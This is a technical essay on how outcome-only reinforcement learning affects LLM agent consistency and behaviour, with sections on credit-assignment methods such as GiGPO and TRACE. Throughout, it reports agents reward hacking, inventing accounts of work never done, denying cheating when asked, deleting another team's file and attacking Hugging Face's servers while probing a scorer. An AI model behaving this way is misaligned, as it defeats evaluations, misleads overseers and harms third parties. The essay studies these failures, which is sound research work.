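In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) looked for the narrowing during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO, with a reward for right answers. As training went on, they counted the problems each model had solved at least once and the different answers it had tried, then compared these counts with those from the same number of attempts by the untrained model. The model in training solved problems faster at first but eventually fell behind. It also tried fewer different answers, even on problems it had never solved.

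This last finding is the most relevant to consistency. GRPO provides no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails, so the narrowing must have spread through the shared weights from problems the model had solved. Song and colleagues therefore provide fairly direct evidence that outcome-only training can make a model's failures more alike, and so reduce error-incoherence.

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that, during training on checkable answers, the model accumulated wrong lines of reasoning in which it had grown more confident, and its output became less varied as a result. Penalising these errors more heavily improved Pass@K, especially for large K, without lowering success on a single attempt. Like the results of Song and colleagues, this suggests that errors recur from run to run.

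*What Broke & Why* (2026), a small replication, reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls the answer decisive, but it adds little evidence because the test had only 30 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines models' internal representations and concludes that training changed the probabilities of their final outputs, but not how they internally represent arithmetic errors.

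Outcome rewards don't have to narrow a model's answers. Song and colleagues added a bonus for final answers the model had rarely given, or a penalty for repeating an answer within a batch. Both changes use only the final answer, and both improved accuracy while preserving more variety. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher success rates both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts, but the training added guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the improvement doesn't show what the outcome reward would have achieved alone.

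### Repeated runs of newer agents

Most of these studies used small models on single-answer problems. For evidence on deployed agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 research questions from GAIA, which require browsing and handling files, and 26 customer-service cases from τ-bench. (The researchers left out the other 24 cases in that set because they contained errors.)

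They scored the consistency of results by averaging this quantity over tasks, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four have the same outcome, and 0.04 if only three do. Chance agreement inflates the score slightly, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs.

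Unlike error-incoherence, this score treats success and failure alike, so a high score alone is no reason to trust an agent. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a true score of 0.64, the same as one with a 10% chance, whereas their error-incoherence is 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. In the results listed in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. One that succeeded 50.3% of the time had only 0.55, and one that succeeded 79.0% of the time had 0.87.

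Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists overall consistency, a measure that also covers the agent's actions and costs, as 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other.

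Some of this variation has nothing to do with choosing actions at random. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero wherever they could, so that those models should always pick their most likely token. Results still varied, partly because tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change which token comes out on top. (Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so those models kept their defaults.)

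Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable non-reasoning models, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. This is only mild evidence against the view that outcome-based training makes agents erratic, because the models differ in many other ways and the reliability score also covers things such as how well a model handles reworded instructions. The study also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

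*ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on rebuilding circuits by experimenting on their pins. Each agent attempted each of 18 tasks twice. When the agents weren't told what the circuit does, Astra passed 5 tasks both times and Opus 5.5 passed 6, and each model's two scores on the same task differed by about 15 or 16 percentage points on average. When they were told, the average gap fell to 11.0 points for Astra and 7.1 for Opus 5.5. Two weaker models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, had small gaps only because they scored close to zero both times.

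Inconsistency can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran its tasks three times with 25 models and got identical results for 86.6% of the 733 combinations of model and task. Most of the inconsistent combinations involved a small set of tasks where timing mattered. Three matching runs are weak evidence of consistency, however, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would produce them 73% of the time.

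In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models each made about ten attempts at 19 tasks with software tools. They usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently, and those differences had no clear effect on success. On longer and more open-ended tasks, however, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents took similar kinds of action but in varying order.

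### How narrower choices can give inconsistent results

Training can make each choice more predictable but the results of long tasks less predictable. Suppose an agent picks a suitable action 90% of the time before training and 98% of the time afterwards, and one unsuitable action ruins the task.

| Turns | Success before | Two runs differ before | Success after | Two runs differ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
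| 5 | 59% | 48% | 90% | 17% |
| 34 | 3% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 13% | 23% |

The trained agent is more consistent than before training on five-turn tasks but less consistent on the longer ones, which the untrained agent almost always failed. The success rate was closest to 50% on tasks of about seven turns before training and about 34 turns afterwards. If developers give the better agent longer tasks, users may see as much inconsistency as before, even though the agent has improved at every length.

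Real agents can recover from some mistakes, as the previous section described, which moves the coin-flip point to even longer tasks. But each action also changes what the agent sees next, so a small early difference can lead two runs into different situations, which moves the point back toward shorter tasks. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, runs tended to diverge early. If the invoice agent opens the tax file first on Monday and the printing file first on Tuesday, it may be confident at every later turn on both days and still submit different repairs.

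Unfamiliar tasks are another source of variation. Training narrows the choices the agent has practised, but it may leave several options about equally likely in unfamiliar situations. This variation may be limited, because Song and colleagues found that the narrowing spread to problems their models had never solved. On an unfamiliar task, an agent could therefore guess differently on each run or make the same confident mistake every time. No study described here establishes which is more common in agents trained only on outcomes.

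### An experiment that would isolate the reward

Researchers could test whether outcome-only rewards cause inconsistency between runs by training copies of one model on the same long tasks, with the same algorithm and number of episodes. One group of copies would get only the final score, another would also get feedback on individual turns, and a third would learn by imitating successful attempts, with no reward. Each group needs several copies trained with different random seeds, because otherwise a difference between groups could be due to chance.

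The researchers would then run each copy at least 30 times on short familiar tasks, long familiar tasks and long unfamiliar ones, with the same sampling settings and turn limits. If an agent solves a task half the time, its measured success rate over 30 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too imprecise to judge one task but good enough for an average over a few hundred.

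The comparison must also account for success rates. If feedback on turns raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 90%, two runs will agree more often simply because the agent is better, and error-incoherence will rise for the same reason. The researchers should therefore compare copies at points in training where they succeed about equally often on each task. On a single pass-or-fail test, the copies' results will then be about equally consistent, because the success rate determines every measure of that consistency. The agents can still differ in how they reach those results, so the researchers would also need to record the order of actions, the files each agent changed and the point at which runs diverged.

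If the copies trained only on final scores took more varied or disorderly paths than the others at equal success rates, the likely cause would be the lack of feedback on individual turns. If the copies differed only in how often they succeeded, outcome-only reward could still cause inconsistent results, but only by leaving the agent less capable. If every group, including the one that learned by imitation, became less consistent on long tasks as it improved, the inconsistency would have more to do with tasks near the limit of the agent's ability than with the reward.

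## Reports from frontier models: disorder, or consistent pursuit of the score

Developers and outside evaluators have seen frontier models behave strangely and have often blamed reinforcement learning. In one case, a model kept writing an answer that its own calculation had ruled out, and tests of its internal workings support part of that explanation. In most other cases, the link to training is plausible but untested. Some agents that look confused may be consistently doing what raises their score.

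### An answer the model had just ruled out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model sometimes wavered between two answers to a problem during training. In one case, it had to find the area S of a triangle. It derived −S/2 = −12 and correctly concluded that S is 24, but kept writing 48. It noted the mistake several times, derived 24 again, and gave 48 as its final answer.

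The answer key was wrong, so training had given the model a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with this kind of error, and suggests that the model had memorised the rewarded answer while its reasoning still led to the correct one.

Policy-gradient training could cause this. Suppose the model attempts the problem eight times and only one attempt ends in 48. GRPO reinforces that attempt strongly because its high score is rare in the group. If the attempt derived 24 and then wrote 48, the update reinforces both the derivation and the answer that contradicts it. Other problems with correct answer keys keep rewarding sound algebra. Anthropic may use a different algorithm, but any method that gives the whole attempt one score has this effect.

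Anthropic traced which internal features had contributed to the output "48" and found one that promotes this number and was already active as the model processed the problem statement. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced a description of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The wrong number therefore probably came from a memorised answer to that problem, not from an arithmetic error. Mang and colleagues suspected a similar cause for miracle steps, but in those cases the memorised answer was correct.

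These checks support the claim that the model had memorised 48, but they don't show that the reward caused this. The model might have seen the same wrong answer in text during earlier training. To test this, Anthropic could train two copies from the same starting point, one with the wrong key and one with the right key, and compare how often they thrash.

The wrong answer key is also a separate problem from outcome-only reward, because a model trained to imitate a solution ending in 48 could learn the same answer. Outcome-only reward contributes because it does not penalise the contradiction between the derivation and the answer, as a grader of individual steps might have.

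Thrashing appears to be rare. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, puts it at about 0.01% of that model's transcripts, roughly 70% less than in Opus 4.6. That implies about one in 3,000 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview usually recovered, though it sometimes gave up and returned no answer. Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and expects it to be rare outside training. Anthropic also found an internal feature for panic and anxiety active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, but the feature was also active in many long reasoning traces that expressed no distress, so this figure is not the rate of thrashing.

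In one Mythos Preview example, the model repeatedly wrote the wrong variable name in a program. It is less obvious that a wrong answer key caused this, so thrashing may have more than one cause.

In the triangle case, the model's reasoning is disorderly, but it still pursues the score by ending with the answer that training rewarded. If it ended with 48 on every run, its error-incoherence would be zero, however much it wavered before answering.

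### Accounts of work that never happened

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. Transluce listed outcome-based training among the possible causes. This is plausible because a false account of the work doesn't lower a score based only on the answer. As an outside organisation, Transluce could not retrain o3 to test the explanation, so it remained a hypothesis.

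Outcome-only reward can also favour a confident guess over an honest admission that the model can't solve a problem. The admission scores 0, while guessing with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average. Training therefore favours guessing even when most guesses are wrong, unless the developer penalises wrong answers more heavily than missing ones.

Halstead and Westover tested how a false claim depends on the prompt. They gave one of OpenAI's o-series models a prompt containing the number 6340427 and a comment implying that it was prime. The model found no factors and almost always concluded that the number was prime, but it also tended to claim falsely that it had searched exhaustively, which would have meant trying all 368 primes up to 2,518. When the researchers removed the comment, the model's conclusion hardly changed, but the false claims became much less common.

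The model invented a search more often when the prompt already implied the answer, so it was not doing so at random or out of a fixed habit. This fits the idea that the model supplied whatever justification the expected answer seemed to need, but the experiment changed only the prompt, so it can't show which part of training was responsible. Halstead and Westover look for an explanation in deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used to make these models follow its rules. The model first imitates examples of reasoning that follows the rules, then goes through reinforcement learning.

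The Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o3* gives a broader diagnosis of over-optimisation, where a training process powerful enough to find the flaws in its environment or reward produces odd behaviour. The idea covers many of these cases, but it is hard to test because it doesn't predict which oddity will appear. A model that invents a search and a model that mixes languages, as R1-Zero did, could both count as over-optimised.

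Newer models still show false confidence. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but it also made slightly more false factual claims. Accuracy and false claims can both rise if a model declines fewer questions. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20, might later get 66 right and 22 wrong, and decline 12. Rewarding right answers would encourage that change, but so could other parts of training.

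### Strange behaviour that raises the score

The invoice agent could pass a weak set of tests by changing only the three invoices they cover. If it ignored the tax file and spent several turns reading the tests first, it would baffle a reviewer who expected a repair, but this would be an efficient way to pass. An agent that did this on every run would be behaving consistently. This is reward hacking, and better control over its reasoning might only make the agent better at it.

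Another agent might make the same edit because it misread the task and thought those three invoices were the only faulty ones. A single transcript might not reveal the difference, which matters because the first agent needs a better verifier and the second needs to read more carefully.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In November, OpenAI published a further investigation, which found that some agents had read scoring code and some had noted that the grading was automatic, according to *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These findings suggest that the agents had a fairly steady interest in the score, even though an attack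 on an outside company may look like agents out of control. The findings don't show how the agents acquired that interest, and reasoning traces can be an unreliable guide to what drives behaviour.

Earlier models had also exploited scorers. The Decoder reported that METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of test cases during a three-week evaluation of o3 before its release. But the rate among models of that period reached 100% of runs on some research tasks where the model could see the scoring function, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

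These figures are compatible. If an agent cheats on every run of one task in 100 and never on the others, it cheats in 1% of runs. A low average can therefore hide behaviour that is predictable once an evaluator knows which tasks trigger it.

### Repeating the run and changing the scoring

Evaluators can tell disorder from pursuit of the score by checking whether the behaviour recurs across runs and whether it changes when the scoring changes.

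| Recurs across runs | Changes with the scoring | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent pursues the score |
| Yes | No | The agent has a fixed habit or a lasting misunderstanding |
| No | Yes | The agent pursues the score but finds the shortcut only sometimes |
| No | No | The agent's behaviour is disorderly |

Suppose the invoice agent alters just the three tested invoices in 24 of 30 runs. The developers then tell it that the final check will use 500 invoices it can't see in advance, and the count falls to 2 of 30. That drop of 73 percentage points is more than eight times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the rate had stayed near 24 in 30, a habit or a misunderstanding would have been a more likely cause of the behavior.

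Detecting rare behaviour takes far more runs. If an agent does something strange in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 runs will not show it. For a behaviour as rare as thrashing in Mythos Preview, an evaluator would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An evaluator can tell a finished agent about a new scoring rule to see whether it responds to what it knows about the score. To find out whether the reward produced the behaviour, a developer has to change the reward and train the agent again. A finished agent receives no reward, so it might keep using a trick it learned during training even after being told that the rule has changed. The evaluator would then see what looks like a fixed habit, and only retraining would show that the reward had created it.

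The wording of the new scoring rule may also affect the agent's behaviour, separately from the change in scoring. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in four scenarios and found their behaviour highly sensitive to prompt variations. Evaluators therefore need a control that rewords the instructions without changing the scoring. If behaviour changes as much in the control as it does under the new rule, the scoring doesn't explain the change.

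Evaluators can also remove the shortcut without changing the scoring. When Anthropic improved its detection of cheating on BrowseComp, a test of web research, it found 11 problems that a team of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and ran the problems again, and the agents still solved eight of them. In those eight cases, the agents had taken a shortcut even though they were able to do the task properly.

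### When the rules for acceptance change

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to the first version of this test. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submitted work. In one experiment, the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

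Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most also copied one labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

If the agents were pursuing the score, we would expect them to copy accepted cheats more often, as they did. But an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to copy a rejected cheat, so some of the copying must have another cause, such as imitation or learning that a shortcut exists. The agents may also have doubted that a later check would catch them.

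The effect lasted beyond the original task. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents varied a great deal in whether they cheated, but much of the variation followed what they had seen, so an evaluator who didn't know what each agent had read could mistake it for randomness.

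An informal test in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) had a very different result. Mawer planted an approved test hack in a code repository and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on it 200 times. No run removed the hack and none copied it, so the true rate of copying in that setting is probably below 1.5%. Mawer argues that cheating spreads through the rules for accepting work, not through examples in the code. Vaid's results are hard to reconcile with that, because agents copied cheats even when they were labelled as rejected. The two set-ups differed in more than the rules, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

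Both studies tested models that had already been trained, so the results can show what triggers cheating but not whether outcome-only reward made the models prone to it.

### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, TechCrunch reported on tests of whether AI agents cheat, run by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI safety. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines some of the tracker's results with others relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

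| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese report on the results, describes reward hacking as a difficult problem for developers who rely on reinforcement learning. It also cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But reinforcement learning can't by itself explain the large differences in the table, because all major general-purpose models now go through it. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The details of the rewards, the quality of the verifiers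 and any training against cheating could all matter, but the rates don't show which of these made the difference.

An average cheating rate also doesn't show whether an agent cheats consistently. A model with a rate of 20% might cheat on every run in five of 25 scenarios and never in the rest, so two runs of the same scenario would always have the same outcome. Or it might cheat on a fifth of the runs in every scenario, in which case two runs would differ 32% of the time. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so results for individual variants could help distinguish these patterns.

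Gray Swan defines reward hacking broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent may have ignored the other team because only the freed space mattered to its goal, or it may have carelessly failed to check whether the file was in use. Some of the runs that count as cheating could therefore involve disorder.

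CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, with an 11% probability of cheating, while Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%. The difference between 4.1% and 11% for Opus 5.5 shows that a cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model.

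IT Brew also links cheating to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says such training may inadvertently teach models to hide from monitors. The same concern leads some developers to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces. Mazeika says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. When they do, part of the problem may be that the original instructions didn't make clear which methods were allowed.

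Asking a model why it did something is a poor substitute for testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Press.lv's Russian-language account of the tests, *ИИ дали невозможное задание — и он полез взламывать экзаменаторов*, says the models admitted cheating in fewer than half of cases. Some reasoning traces left out the real purpose of an action. Others noted that the next step would break the rules before the model took it anyway, which is evidence against simple confusion. More capable models did not necessarily cheat more, and the tendency to cheat depended on how developers had trained them.

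### Why the role of the reward remains an inference

AI companies do not publish the full design of their rewards. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes large-scale reinforcement learning without specifying what earned a reward. Anthropic lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among the methods it used for Opus 4.6. These methods usually reward responses that a person or a model prefers, rather than checking a final result. The triangle problem shows that at least some of the training also used answer keys, but not how much.

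The same behaviour could therefore come from different training influences. A model might claim to have searched exhaustively because a verifier checked only its answer, because human raters preferred confident explanations, or because it had imitated solutions that made such claims. An outsider with access only to the finished model can repeat or reword the prompt, but can't retrain the model without one of these influences.

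A company could give useful evidence without disclosing its whole design by reporting the average advantage of training episodes that contained each kind of strange behaviour. If episodes with invented searches scored better than other attempts at the same problem, the reward favoured those episodes, though the searches might not have caused the higher scores. If they scored the same or worse, the behaviour more likely came from spillover between similar situations, from chance, or from earlier training.

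## Giving finer feedback, and what it costs

Developers can divide the final score more finely among an agent's turns or add scores for individual turns. Both approaches have raised success rates in experiments with small models. But agents can learn new strange behaviour from the added scores, and few of the experiments checked whether the agents became less erratic or incoherent.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

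*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposed GiGPO, the method for crediting single actions that Zhu and colleagues later tried. Several attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same web page, partly because agents go round in circles. GiGPO relies on these shared states and identifies them after the episodes have ended, so it needs no extra runs.

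1. Run the agent several times on the same task and compute an advantage for each episode, as GRPO does.
2. Find every state that occurred more than once, whether in different episodes or in the same one, and collect the actions the agent took from it.
3. Give each of these actions a return, which is the final score multiplied by the discount γ once for every turn that remained.
4. Subtract the average return of all the actions taken from that state. The result is the action's step advantage.
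5. Add the step advantage to the episode's advantage.

Suppose the invoice agent makes three attempts, and each begins with a test run in which one test fails. In episode A, the agent then opens the tax file, fixes the rounding, and tests and hands in the change. In episode B, it first deletes the printing file and restores it, which brings it back to the same state, and then does what it did in A. In episode C, it changes sound code in the printing file and fails. With a discount of 0.95, the actions taken from the shared state compare like this:

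| Action | Episode | Return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the tax file | A | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Deletes the printing file | B | 0.81 | +0.16 | +0.49 |
| Opens the tax file | B, second visit | 0.90 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| Changes the printing file | C | 0 | −0.65 | −1.32 |

(These figures leave out the division by the standard deviation, as one of GiGPO's two versions does.)

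GRPO would give the deletion the same advantage as opening the tax file. GiGPO gives it slightly less, but still encourages it, because a slow success scores higher than a failure. The difference matters more once the agent always succeeds. Without episode C, GRPO would give every action zero advantage, since both remaining episodes score 1. GiGPO would give the deletion −0.06 and opening the tax file +0.03. The version that divides by the standard deviation would magnify these to −1.41 and +0.71.

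GiGPO can therefore discourage a harmless detour, which a perfect value model can't do if the score ignores the detour. This depends on the discount, because if γ were 1, every action in episode B would have a return of 1, and deleting the file would look as good as opening the right one. But a discount also changes what the agent learns to prefer. With γ at 0.95, a shortcut that works 65% of the time has a higher return than a careful route that always works but takes ten turns longer. The undiscounted episode advantage favors the careful route, so the agent's preference depends on how much weight each advantage gets. Feng and colleagues weighted them equally.

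In experiments, GiGPO raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.8% with GRPO to about 86% in ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to between 65% and 67% in WebShop, depending on the version of GiGPO. A seven-billion-parameter model improved by 12 to 13 points in ALFWorld and by 7 to 9 in WebShop. These are averages over three training runs. Results got worse when the researchers removed the step advantages, especially on the harder tasks, so comparing single actions seems to be responsible for the improvement. GiGPO added about half a second to training steps that took six minutes.

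### When states don't match

GiGPO needs states that match exactly. A household simulation has a limited number of rooms and objects, but a search agent writes its own queries and may rarely see the same results twice. If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. Tao and colleagues included GiGPO when they tested TRACE on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. GiGPO scored 27.7% with a four-billion-parameter model and 33.0% with a larger one, compared with 30.0% and 36.4% for GRPO. A lack of matching states would explain why GiGPO didn't help, but not why it did slightly worse.

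Fang and colleagues' method, ProxMO, replaces exact matching with a weighted comparison across every episode of the same task. Each weight is proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1), and the similarity depends on the words in the two states' descriptions. If three states have similarities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. In ALFWorld, the smaller model succeeded in 90.6% of tasks with ProxMO, compared with 85.2% with GiGPO and 70.3% with GRPO. Part of this gain comes from ProxMO's adjustment for a task's success rate, but removing the similarity weights hurt performance more than removing that adjustment. A weakness is that nearly identical descriptions can differ in the one word that matters, such as "passed" or "failed".

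Two states can also look the same when they shouldn't be compared. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALFWorld in which an agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands. By the second visit, it has already found and moved an object it needs. Any action it takes then is more likely to be followed by success because less work remains, and a method that compares the two visits would credit the action for that earlier progress.

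MCGPO compares two actions only if both the state and the recorded progress match. It also requires evidence about both actions from other episodes. These conditions make each comparison fairer but leave fewer comparisons. Adding MCGPO to GraphGPO, a stronger relative of GiGPO, raised average success by 0.5 to 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 models and by 4 to 5 points in WebShop with Qwen3 models. The smallest gain is well within the variation between training runs. In WebShop, the recorded progress also used information from the task's scorer, such as whether the product had the right price, so the agent learned from more than the final score.

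### Crediting a turn for making the answer more predictable

TRACE doesn't need matching states, but it requires a question with a known answer. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the model from before training computes how probable the right answer is, given the transcript so far. A call that turns up useful evidence should make that answer more probable.

Let ℓₖ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls. It is zero if the answer is certain and negative otherwise. TRACE turns it into a distance from the answer, and credits each call with the relative change in that distance:

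dₖ = −ℓₖ + 0.1

credit for the next call = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A call that halves the distance earns log 2, or about 0.69, whether the agent was far from the answer or close to it. A call that changes nothing earns zero, and one that makes the answer less probable earns a negative credit. The credits add up to log(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of calls, so an agent can't raise the total by searching for the same thing again. (The constant 0.1 keeps the logarithm finite.)

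In one example, the agent had to find out who managed a suicide-prevention programme for the British rail industry. Its four tool calls scored +1.63, −1.03, −1.04 and +6.05. The second and third opened plausible pages that didn't contain the answer, and the fourth opened one that named the manager, Ian Stevens.

The method also credits useful turns in failed episodes. Another agent had to count how many of three women shared a surname. It had gathered enough evidence for the right answer, 2. But it then searched an incomplete page for the name "Bush", found nothing, and concluded that the answer was 0. That search received a credit of −4.05, while most of the earlier calls received positive credit.

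Before using these credits in training, TRACE averages each call's credit with those of the next two calls, weighting them 1, 0.8 and 0.64. It does this because a search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one of them, so the search should get some of the credit for what follows. But the averaging can also credit calls that didn't help. In the railway example, it gives the four calls 0.06, 0.82, 2.11 and 6.05. The two pages that led nowhere now have positive credit, and more of it than the first call, which did help. TRACE multiplies the averaged credit by 0.2 and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. Calls near the end of an episode also get an extra share of the final result.

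Tao and colleagues trained two models this way, using the same final score, tools and questions as in their GRPO runs:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.4% | 36.4% | 42.6% |

The paper highlights TRACE's gain over the untrained models, but training on the final score alone produced about four-fifths of that gain. The turn credits added 5.6 and 6.2 percentage points, which is still a useful improvement, and TRACE also outperformed GRPO on three other sets of research questions. For the larger model, however, another outcome-only method, GSPO, reached 39.7%, which halves TRACE's advantage.

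The results also depend on the settings. When the researchers spread credit over too many later calls, the smaller model scored 28.9%, slightly below GRPO. Giving the turn credits too much weight also lowered the score. These were single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

TRACE suits questions with short answers. The invoice agent's repair can take many forms, so the probability of one version of the code would be a poor measure of progress. The frozen model's probabilities also don't distinguish evidence from a lucky guess. If the agent puts the right name in a search query before any page has mentioned it, the model gives the answer a higher probability, and the guess may get credit that should go to a later check.

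### Points for going in circles

A developer can also reward the agent for progress along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how this can go wrong. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

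The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished. On average, the program scored 20% higher than human players.

This boat was pursuing points very effectively, though a spectator might call it erratic. It was also rewarded often, so frequent feedback doesn't guarantee orderly behaviour. If the only reward had been for finishing, driving in circles would have earned nothing, but the program might have struggled to learn at all.

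The same thing could happen to the invoice agent. Suppose it earns 1 for a successful repair and a bonus of 0.1 each time it opens the tax file. A direct repair that opens the file once earns 1.1, but opening and closing the file 20 times without repairing anything earns 2.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as an example of reward shaping, or giving rewards on the way to a goal to make it easier to learn. It warns that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Tao and colleagues credit this condition to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

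The developer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which should be higher the closer the agent is to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus:

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent earns the increase in potential when it makes progress and pays it back when it loses ground. Call the states of an episode s₁, s₂ and so on, and set the potential to zero once the episode has ended. The discounted bonuses then add up to:

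[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₁)

When the bonuses are summed over an attempt, every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so the bonuses shift the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and don't change which policy is best.

Suppose the potential for the invoice task is 0 at the start, 0.4 once the agent has found the fault, and 0.8 once it has repaired it, with no discount. A successful agent earns 0.4 for finding the fault, 0.4 for repairing it, and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for handing in the change. The total is 1, as it would be without the bonuses. If the agent undoes the repair and makes it again, it loses 0.4 and then regains it. The potential must end at zero so that an agent that finds the fault and then gives up loses the 0.4 it earned.

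The same guarantee means these bonuses don't favour a direct repair over a harmless detour. An agent that makes and undoes the repair five times before completing it also earns a total of 1. To make the detour worse, the developer has to change what counts as best, for example by subtracting a penalty for each turn, discounting delayed success as GiGPO does, or varying the turn limit as BudgetMix does.

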